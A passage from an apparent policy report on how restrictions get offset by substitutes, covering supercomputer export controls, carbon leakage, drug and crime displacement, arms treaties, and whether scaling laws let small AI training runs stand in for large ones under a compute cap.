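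*Building on the Basics* (1995) supplied much of the basis for the relaxation of export controls that Clinton announced in October 1995, according to a Georgia Tech catalogue entry for the study. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in a 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find a use for such computers that was extremely important, that a hostile state was likely to pursue, and that controls would seriously slow.

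### American machines in Russian weapons laboratories

Russia had a large archive of nuclear test data but poor computers. Its economic crisis had ended most Soviet-era supercomputer projects, and its engineers were turning to Western processors. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, discussed whether such technology could still be controlled. One co-author, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories.

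In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories. A reseller supplied IBM computers to the other, Arzamas-16, in 1996 and 1997. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced in January 1997 that the country had acquired American supercomputers and said they would help it maintain its nuclear weapons under the test ban.

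The 1996 rules let companies sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Russia without a licence. Selling any high-performance computer to a nuclear weapons laboratory still required one, but companies had to work out for themselves which kind of buyer they had. Silicon Graphics said it had understood that the computers were for environmental research. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid a $1 million criminal fine.

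By then the laboratories had the machines. The sales had broken the rules, so they are evidence of weak enforcement more than of displacement. Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling high-performance computers to countries such as Russia and China. If any of the departments involved objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The law also required the president to justify each increase in the limit.

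### Why clusters defeated the limit

The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could legally import many slower ones and link them into a cluster. Software divides a calculation among the machines, which exchange intermediate results over a network. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole control system "ineffective" for this reason.

In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000–4,000 MTOPS. In theory, eight processors at 3,500 each would together match the limit of 28,000. In practice, the machines in a cluster lose time waiting for data from each other. Livermore scientists estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. At that efficiency, a buyer would need about 24 processors. An exporter could sell each of them without a licence, and linking them would add 10–30 per cent to the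 cost.

This loss depends on the problem. A cluster does very well when each machine can work alone for a long time, as in trying different keys to break a code. Early clusters performed poorly on weather models because each part of the grid needs frequent updates from its neighbours. Nuclear simulations also use grids, so clusters were probably a less efficient substitute for weapons designers than for code-breakers.

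Los Alamos officials told GAO that people all over the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters, although operating them was harder. Without a manufacturer's software to schedule jobs and move files, staff had to do much of this by hand. Livermore thought this might be less of a problem in countries where skilled labour was cheap.

GAO described 12 possible remedies, including counting processors, restricting software and attaching monitoring devices to exported machines, but did not assess whether they were feasible. Officials could also have tried to control the networking equipment that links computers into a cluster, but companies in many countries already made it.

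GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made almost the opposite complaint, that the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS too soon. Officials had relied on industry forecasts that ten companies would sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors early that year. When the auditors contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one. The law also required the government to assess what the faster machines would do for Chinese or Russian weapons programmes, but it had not done so. Defence officials said they had based the level on the market and what they thought they could control, not on the machines' military uses.

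The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but replied that effective control was no longer possible, because clusters could do most of the same work. It pointed out that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving to clusters. The Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed and thought countries of concern still faced serious obstacles. Both views are plausible for 2002, when a cluster was a usable but inferior substitute. But clusters were improving each year, which favoured the State Department's position.

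In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new measure that gave more weight to specialised vector processors than to ordinary ones. The limit started at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and had risen almost 40-fold, to 29 trillion, by the end of 2018. The new measure still rated individual systems, so clusters remained a problem.

A compute threshold for AI is harder to evade this way, because it applies to the total operations in a training run, wherever the processors are. To enforce it, officials must know which machines were used.

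### How much computing a weapon needs

American scientists designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators. By 1995 a personal computer was more than enough for a basic design, according to Goodman and colleagues, and a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" simulations. Controls on supercomputers were therefore unlikely to stop a state from building a first weapon.

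For more advanced weapons, they thought a country needed a computer of at least 1,500 MTOPS and data from nuclear tests. Without the data, no computer then available was likely to be enough, so they concluded that test data mattered more than computing power. Sandia's ASCI Red was roughly 700 times as fast as their minimum, but the United States needed that speed to replace tests, a much harder task.

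The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) likewise found that such computers were not needed to design a nuclear warhead, although it judged that China was using them for nuclear weapons work. In 2001 the US Energy Department concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers, helping them examine likely gaps in their knowledge and complete studies faster.

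The scarcer input therefore differed from country to country. Pakistan lacked test data, while Russia had plenty but lacked modern computers, which made the American machines at Russian laboratories more valuable. China was somewhere in between. Export controls could reduce the offset share most in countries that already had test data, but those countries also had the most skilled scientists to work around the controls.

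### China turns to its own chips

By 2013 China had the world's fastest ranked computer, Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors and reached 33.9 × 10^15 operations per second. China planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips. The US government refused to license the sale, and in February 2015 it restricted sales to four Chinese organisations, including the supercomputing centre in Guangzhou that housed Tianhe-2. Officials said they believed China was using Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, for "nuclear explosive activities".

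In June 2016 a different Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with 93 × 10^15 operations per second. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and used 40,960 Chinese-designed processors.

China would probably have done most of the work on TaihuLight without the American ban, although some commentators presented the machine as a result of it. TaihuLight appeared only 16 months after the restrictions, too soon for China to have designed the processor and the computer from scratch, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer had used Chinese processors in 2011. The ban may have strengthened political support for the project.

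Tianhe-2 is better evidence of the ban's direct effect. Its developers replaced the missing Intel chips with a Chinese accelerator, and the upgraded machine entered the rankings in 2018 at 61 × 10^15 operations per second. They had hoped to reach about 100 × 10^15 in 2015. The restrictions seem to have delayed this project by about three years and reduced its performance, but China as a whole was without a faster computer for little more than a year.

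In April 2021 the United States restricted more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the national centre in Shenzhen. It began broad controls on AI chips in 2022. Five years after the 2021 restrictions, Shenzhen's LineShine became the fastest ranked computer in the world.

### What the government gained

The controls made computing slower and more expensive to obtain. Indian and Chinese engineers spent years developing machines they might otherwise have bought, and cluster owners needed more processors and staff. Delays of about three years were useful to the United States when its own computers were doubling in speed every year or two. But the engineers learned from the work, and they could use that knowledge when Washington imposed its next restriction.

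No public evidence shows that the controls completely prevented any state from simulating nuclear weapons, and they did not stop India and Pakistan from testing in 1998. Their effect on the quality of foreign weapons codes is unknown, partly because the US government hardly studied it. In 1998, Goodman and his co-authors asked American agencies which countries could productively use fast computers for which military purposes, and received few answers.

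Licensing gave officials information about buyers. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. The government approved 15, including six for China, and could attach conditions on where each machine was kept and what its owner could run on it. This information mattered because fast computers could reduce or even eliminate visible signs of weapons work, such as large factories and live tests, according to a 2001 American intelligence assessment.

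Each increase in the limit removed more sales from this record, and officials had trouble checking the sales that remained. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 unfinished inspections of computers in China, where the Chinese government decided when American inspectors could visit. That June, to warn exporters, the department published a list of 11 foreign buyers and other parties it had been unable to check, nine of them in China.

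## How much displacement do bans and limits cause in other fields?

The nuclear record has few numbers on displacement, but researchers in other fields have better data. They can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, deaths or burglaries before and after a rule, and often compare places where the rule applied with places where it did not. Their estimates of the offset share range from below zero to about 1, so the reasons for the differences are more useful than an average for judging a new restriction.

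### A model with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides a standard economic model of how effort moves between activities. It analyzes how an employer should pay a worker who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is a proposal to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect creative thinking and writing and drill pupils in the basic skills the tests covered.

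A hypothetical example shows why the critics could be right. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and will divide the time as the school asks. Pupils need both basic skills and creative thinking, so suppose the value of the teaching is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. With 20 hours on each, the value is 400. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher now works 50 hours but spends them all on basic skills, because time spent on creative thinking would reduce the bonus, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

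The same model describes what happens when an authority restricts the measured task instead of rewarding it. An hour on task 1 makes the next hour on task 2 more costly to the worker, because time and attention are limited. Call that increase C₁₂, and call the increase caused by an additional hour on task 2 itself C₂₂. A worker who has to give up one hour of task 1 will add time to task 2 until its cost is back where it was, which takes

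C₁₂ / C₂₂ hours

If this switching ratio is 1, the two tasks compete for the same hours and all the time lost from the restricted task goes to the other, whereas at 0 the tasks are independent and none of it does. The ratio is negative when doing one task makes the other easier, so restricting one reduces both. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the ratio to work out how much an employer should reduce a bonus to protect unmeasured work.

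How much the switch matters depends on what the substitute achieves. Suppose the ratio is 0.4, so that a ban on 100 hours of one activity adds 40 hours of another, and each of those hours is half as effective. The substitute restores the equivalent of 20 hours, an offset share of 0.2:

offset share = switching ratio × relative effect of the substitute

A restriction can therefore fail even if few people switch, provided the substitute is potent enough.

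Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that an employer who cannot measure a task can still keep workers' effort on it by limiting what else they may do. Their model predicts that a firm will let a salesperson on commission do more personal business during working hours than an office worker on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to focus on the job. Similarly, a regulator who cannot measure a substitute may still be able to restrict access to it.

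### Carbon emissions that move elsewhere

The best-studied example of displacement is carbon leakage. In an emissions trading system, a government caps the total emissions of certain industries and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. The permits raise costs inside the system, so some production may move outside it. The leakage rate is the offset share for emissions:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the system / fall in emissions inside it

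Emissions can leak in several ways. Customers may buy from foreign producers that pay no carbon price, or companies may build their next factory abroad. A large carbon market also reduces demand for coal and oil, which lowers world prices and encourages other countries to burn more. Leakage can also be negative, when companies under the cap develop cleaner technology that others then copy.

Most estimates come from economic models that predict a policy's effects. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) compared 25 such studies and found leakage rates between −8 and 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. An earlier set of 25 modelling studies had a mean of 14 per cent. The estimates vary because the policies differ as well as the models.

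Leakage depends heavily on the share of world emissions that a policy covers. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, covering another ten percentage points of global emissions lowered the estimated leakage rate by almost five points. One of the studies they reviewed predicted that leakage through trade would fall from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's efforts. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimated a leakage rate of about 70 per cent for a carbon tax in Denmark alone, and attributed this to EU climate policies. Under a shared cap, for instance, companies in other member states can use the permits that Danish companies no longer need.

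Studies of what companies actually did have found much less leakage in ordinary trade. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies of international trade and found an effect of 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09, so it may well be zero. Most of these studies examined the first three phases of the EU system. Companies with plants both inside and outside the EU did not measurably shift emissions between the two.

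Investment and electricity are exceptions. The pooled effect on investment was 1.07, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.59, and it appeared among French and German firms as well as in Chinese trial schemes where permits averaged only about $5 a tonne. These figures measure changes in outcomes such as the number of foreign subsidiaries, so they are not leakage rates. In the north-eastern United States, where a regional system covers only power plants, utilities imported more electricity from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states. In a model of California's system, leakage was 45 per cent. Electricity generation can shift easily across state lines because imported power is a perfect substitute for local power and the transmission lines already exist.

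Part of the gap between the models and the European trade data comes from the policy. The EU gave exposed industries many free permits during the years that most studies cover, so companies in those industries had little reason to move. Some could also pass permit costs on to customers, and for many these costs were small compared with wages, transport and the effects of the 2008 recession.

The rest comes from what each method can detect. A study that compares regulated with unregulated firms misses any effect that reaches both, such as a fall in the world price of coal. It also misses factories that companies have decided to build abroad but have not yet opened. Many models assume that capital cannot move, so they leave out the form of leakage with the strongest evidence. Leakage from the EU system so far has probably been well below the models' 27 per cent, but the investment results are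 a reason to expect it to grow if free permits disappear.

### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU is now replacing those free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It came into full operation in January 2026, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), and covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers have to buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, emitted in making the goods. If making each tonne of steel emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a company importing 1,000 tonnes would start from 2,000 certificates. It would then deduct an allowance for the free permits that European producers still receive, and any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid.

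No importer has yet bought a certificate under the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM). *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that sales open on 1 February 2027 and that importers have until 30 September 2027 to account for their 2026 imports. Data on how well the charge works are therefore some years away.

The charge could cause displacement of its own if it covers foreign steel but not goods made from steel, because a manufacturer could then avoid it by importing the finished product. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 such goods from the start of 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). They chose products that contain a lot of iron, steel or aluminium and have undergone only minor processing. Both still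 have to adopt the change formally.

In models, border charges reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. Chen and colleagues found a reduction of about eight percentage points, and *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage* (2014) found six. The 2014 paper also concluded that a charge works best if it covers all sectors and refunds the carbon price on exports. A border charge does little about leakage through fuel prices, because when European companies buy less coal, it still becomes cheaper for everyone else.

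### Coca crops and the balloon effect

Drug policy researchers call displacement the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The standard example is coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Earlier researchers noticed that when cultivation fell in Peru and Bolivia, it tended to rise in Colombia, and they concluded that eradication had moved the crop there.

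That pattern is suggestive, but Colombian farmers could also have planted more for domestic reasons, such as weaker eradication. *Diffusion of crime control benefits* (Dávalos and Morales, 2022) tested for displacement within Colombia, using yearly data on 1,116 municipalities from 2001 to 2015. Its model separated the effect of eradication inside a municipality from the effect on neighbouring ones. Each hectare sprayed from the air was followed a year later by 0.09 hectares less new coca in the same municipality and 0.07 hectares less in surrounding ones. At face value, this is an offset share of about −0.8, because the spraying also discouraged planting nearby. Pulling up plants by hand reduced new coca by 0.06 hectares and had no measurable effect on neighbours.

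The result applies only to growers' moves between neighbouring municipalities. It would not capture the longer moves that the earlier studies had described, such as those to a distant part of Colombia or to Peru.

Spraying also had very little direct effect on coca growing, which is easy to mistake for displacement. In 2006 Colombia promised Ecuador that it would stop spraying within 10 kilometres of their border. Because this line was drawn for diplomatic reasons, Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo could compare the two sides to estimate the effect of spraying. In *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, they found that each additional hectare sprayed reduced coca by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares. If some growers moved from the sprayed side into the protected strip, the true effect would be even smaller, because their new fields would widen the difference between the two sides.

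At that rate, spraying 100 hectares of coca removes about three. The other 97 can't be assumed to be displacement, because some of the plants may have survived and some farmers may have replanted the same field. To calculate an offset share, researchers need a good estimate of what the restriction would have achieved if nobody had responded to it, and none exists for coca.

### OxyContin and heroin

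OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill crushed it to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping that version and replaced it with one that was much harder to crush. OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 per cent over the next four years, while the death rate from heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

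Two teams of economists tested whether the new pill was responsible. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, first used a statistical test to estimate when each trend had changed. The most likely months were August 2010 for oxycodone consumption and September for heroin deaths. Consumption of the seven other opioids that the US government tracks did not turn downward at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers was not the cause.

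They then divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone people had used before the change and how easily they could get heroin. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, and rose most in states above the median on both measures. The team found no reduction in heroin and other opioid deaths combined. Each death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, which is an offset share of 1.

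Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reached nearly the same result with a different method. They compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common, and where the new pill should have had more effect, with states where misuse had been rare. Before 2010, the two groups had almost identical levels and trends in heroin deaths. Afterwards, each percentage point by which the new pill cut misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. They calculated that the new pill could account for up to 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change.

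Only a minority of users seem to have switched. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had replaced it with another drug, and 70 per cent of those, or about 23 per cent of the sample, had chosen heroin. The survey was small and covered people in treatment, but its result fits the two-task model. If about one user in four switches to a substitute that is about four times as deadly, the number of deaths stays the same.

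Some researchers doubt that the new pill mattered so much. Heroin deaths had begun to rise slightly in 2007, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the findings on drug laws and reformulations as mixed, with some research dating the switch to before 2010. Neither point explains why the trend changed so sharply within a month of the reformulation, or why it changed most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. A stronger reservation is that these studies, whose data end around 2014, would have missed most of any long-term benefit. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might also keep people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would appear years later.

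### Crime that moves round the corner

Researchers who looked for crime displacement often found little of it, although criminologists had long assumed that a burglar who met a locked door would try the next house. Offenders can also change the time, method or type of crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures such as better locks, street lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them, and in 27 per cent crime also fell in places or at times that the measure had not covered. Where crime moved to other areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

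Crime may fall nearby because offenders don't know exactly where the new cameras or patrols end. It may also fall because an offender works in several streets, and giving up on one street makes the others less worthwhile. In the two-task model, the switching ratio is negative in both cases.

A much larger experiment in Colombia was less encouraging. In 2016 Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green, Ortega and Tobón, 2021) found a modest and uncertain reduction in crime on the treated streets, while property crime increased on streets nearby. The researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3 per cent, though there were signs that murders and rapes fell by about 5 per cent across the city.

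The Bogotá result deserves more weight than any single evaluation in the earlier review, because the city chose the streets at random and the researchers could follow crime across the whole network. Most older studies looked only at an area next to the treated one, and few were large enough to detect a small increase spread over many streets. The researchers suggested that patrols deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones. A thief who wants money can walk to another street, but a fight that police prevent may not happen at all.

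### Household gas in Britain

The clearest case of low displacement comes from suicide prevention, although the prevention was unintended. British homes used to burn gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. During the 1960s and early 1970s, the gas industry switched to cheaper sources for commercial reasons, ending with natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide.

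Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, compiled the figures for England and Wales.

| | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides by household gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| Suicides by all other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| All suicides | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If all 324 additional deaths by other methods were substitutions, the offset share was 324 / 2,345, or about 14 per cent. The true share may have been lower, because suicide was rising in most of Europe in these years and some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. It may also have been higher, because better treatment of depression or of poisoning could have hidden some switching. Total suicides rose again later in the 1970s but stayed well below the level of 1963.

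Many suicidal crises are short, which probably explains the result. A person who could not act at once often did not look for another method, and the crisis passed. Other methods remained available throughout, so lack of access cannot explain the result.

### Warships after 1922

States are more persistent. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It limited each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, known together as capital ships, and mostly forbade building new ones for ten years. The treaty limited cruisers, which were smaller warships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

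Most cruisers of the time were much smaller than the limit, but all five navies now began to build up to it. The resulting ships became known as treaty cruisers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on how many each navy could have. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set numbers for cruisers with 8-inch guns: 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan and the United States then designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which counted as light cruisers. Japan gave its ships mountings that could later take 8-inch guns, and fitted those guns in 1939 and 1940.

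A rough estimate of how much tonnage cruisers replaced is possible for the United States, which gave up ten unfinished capital ships of about 43,000 tons each, or 430,000 tons in total. Its 18 heavy cruisers came to about 180,000 tons, at most 42 per cent of what the treaty had removed. The real share was lower, since the US Navy would have built some cruisers anyway and also scrapped many older battleships. The share of fighting power replaced was lower still, because no cruiser could stand up to a battleship. The treaty did end the battleship race for more than a decade.

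Another substitute, the aircraft carrier, turned out to be better than the battleship. The treaty let navies convert some of their banned hulls into carriers, within a separate limit on carrier tonnage. The United States completed two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Few admirals in 1922 thought carriers could replace battleships, but carriers decided the main battles of the Pacific war twenty years later.

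### Missiles and warheads after 1972

Fifty years after the Washington treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice about what to count. In May 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Satellite photographs could show the launchers but not how many warheads were inside each missile, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

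The United States had been deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, since 1970. By the mid-1970s it had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, which added 1,100 warheads without new silos. By common estimates, the number of American long-range warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to more than 9,000 in 1979, while the Soviet number roughly doubled.

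The freeze did not cause all of this. The American programme began before the agreement, and the United States had chosen to leave multiple warheads out of the talks. Without a freeze, both countries might have built more launchers and put several warheads on those too. The agreement shows that a limit can be kept exactly as written while the threat it was meant to contain keeps growing. Only later treaties addressed the number of warheads on each missile. One signed in 1979 limited how many each type of missile could carry, but it never entered into force. The START treaty of 1991 counted the warheads themselves, using a fixed number for each type of missile and inspections to check it.

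### What makes the offset high or low

The best estimates use different units and come from study designs of very different quality, so the table is a guide to their range, not a ranking.

| Restriction | Unit | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial spraying of coca (Dávalos and Morales) | New coca, neighbouring municipalities only | About −0.8 |
| Carbon monoxide removed from British gas | Suicides | At most 0.14 |
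| Emissions trading, models (Chen and colleagues) | Emissions | −0.08 to 0.9, mean 0.27 |
| Capital ships, United States | Tons of heavy cruisers | At most 0.42 |
| Danish carbon tax, model | Emissions | About 0.7 |
| OxyContin reformulation (Evans and colleagues; Alpert and colleagues) | Overdose deaths, first few years | About 1 |

The offset is high when a close substitute is already available. Electricity generation moves to the next state more easily than steelmaking moves to another continent, and heroin deaths rose most where dealers were already selling heroin. Heavy cruisers were a poor substitute for battleships, so the battleship limit achieved much of its purpose even though every navy built cruisers. The nuclear test ban fits the same pattern, since the offset is high for maintaining tested weapons and very low for inventing new kinds.

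Motive matters almost as much. Thieves, navies and people with addictions still want the same thing after a restriction and will work to get it another way. People in a brief crisis often will not, even when alternatives exist. AI developers belong to the first group. They have long-term plans, large budgets and competitors, so they would probably use any good substitute for a large training run. The encouraging British gas figures are therefore a poor precedent for a training cap.

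Narrow coverage also raises the offset, whether the rule is narrow in geography, as in Denmark, or in what it counts. The freeze on missile launchers did not limit warheads, and the first version of the EU's border charge did not cover goods made of steel. In each case, governments later extended the rule to the substitute, or tried to. For missiles, that took 19 years and depended on inspections that neither side would have accepted in 1972.

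A small shift to a substitute can have a large effect if the substitute is potent enough. Only a few OxyContin users had to switch to heroin for the added heroin deaths to cancel out the deaths prevented, and a handful of hulls converted to aircraft carriers became the most important ships in the US and Japanese navies. Officials who track only how much activity has moved will miss this, especially when the substitute is new and nobody yet knows what it can do.

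The offset can also grow or shrink over time. Companies need years to move a factory, and the cruisers took most of a decade to build, so early studies of such restrictions tend to underestimate displacement. Early studies of restrictions on addictive drugs may overestimate it, because people who were already dependent in 2010 switched within weeks, while any benefit to those who never started would take much longer to appear.

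## Can small training runs stand in for a large one?

When weapons designers could no longer explode a device, they calculated what the explosion would do. AI developers can do something similar with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training computation. They already use small runs to plan large ones. If a cap ruled out the large runs, the small ones would still be legal, but their usefulness would depend on how much developers could learn from them about models that nobody has trained.

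### Predicting a model's error

Researchers call the error in these formulas the loss. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p. The model's loss is the average over many positions. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 13, and a loss of 2.00 to about 1 in 7.

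Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling laws for neural language models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. With enough data, ten times as many parameters cut it by about 16 per cent. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann combined parameters and data in what became the standard formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and chose the constants that best matched the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

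Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58

A run 1,000 times larger would have about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much data. The second term then shrinks by a factor of 32^0.34, or about 3.2, and the third by 32^0.28, or about 2.6:

L = 1.69 + 0.11 + 0.20 = 2.00

The developer has predicted the loss of a 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP run without carrying it out.

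The constants are uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, refitted Hoffmann's data and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, along with different values for the other constants. The two versions' predictions differ by only 0.02 for the run above, but by 0.08 for a run another 1,000 times larger. That is a large difference, because Hoffmann's version predicts an improvement of only 0.20 from the extra computation.

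OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched it closely. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest of these models took at most about 2 × 10^21. That is nearly 500 times less than even the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues proposed, so a cap at that level would not have prevented the forecast.

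### From loss to ability

A developer mostly wants to know what a model will be able to do, and loss is only an indirect guide to that. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using results from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. The forecast was mostly accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

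Test scores are harder to predict than loss partly because they tend to follow an S-curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such a curve to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on a single scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s is the steepness of the curve. When s is 3, a model scores 0.2 per cent if it is two units below the benchmark's difficulty, 5 per cent if it is one unit below, 50 per cent if it is level with it, and 95 per cent if it is one unit above. The underlying improvement is the same at each step, but someone watching only the scores would see an ability appear suddenly. A developer whose small models all score close to zero can't tell whether the steep part of the curve is one unit away or five.

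*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts larger models' test scores in two steps. It first predicts a model's loss on the answers to a specific test, then converts that loss into a score. The small models used to make the forecasts took about 1 per cent of the computation of the two larger models. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers.

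A year later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate step. They found that with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in the training budget. For instance, if every hundredfold increase in computation halves the logarithm, accuracy would rise from 25 per cent to 50, then 71, then 84. This method extrapolated better than the two-step one, so test scores are more predictable than many researchers had believed. It still needs small models that do measurably better than chance.

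In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures, hoping that AI developers would adopt loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses are lower than those in the example above because code is more predictable than ordinary text. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, but it isn't possible to predict from a loss figure which abilities those will be.

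The same data show that a forecast made by extending a trend over time can be years off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one at the new rate. Larger runs, better methods or both could have caused the change. It doesn't refute scaling laws, because they relate loss to computation and data, not to time.

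Scaling laws for loss also don't account for what happens after pre-training, when developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Jared Kaplan, a co-author of the 2020 work on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on this later stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

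*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the gap equals about 16 months of progress by the leading developers, and even a perfect forecast of pre-training loss would not have predicted any of it.

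### Testing a design change on small models

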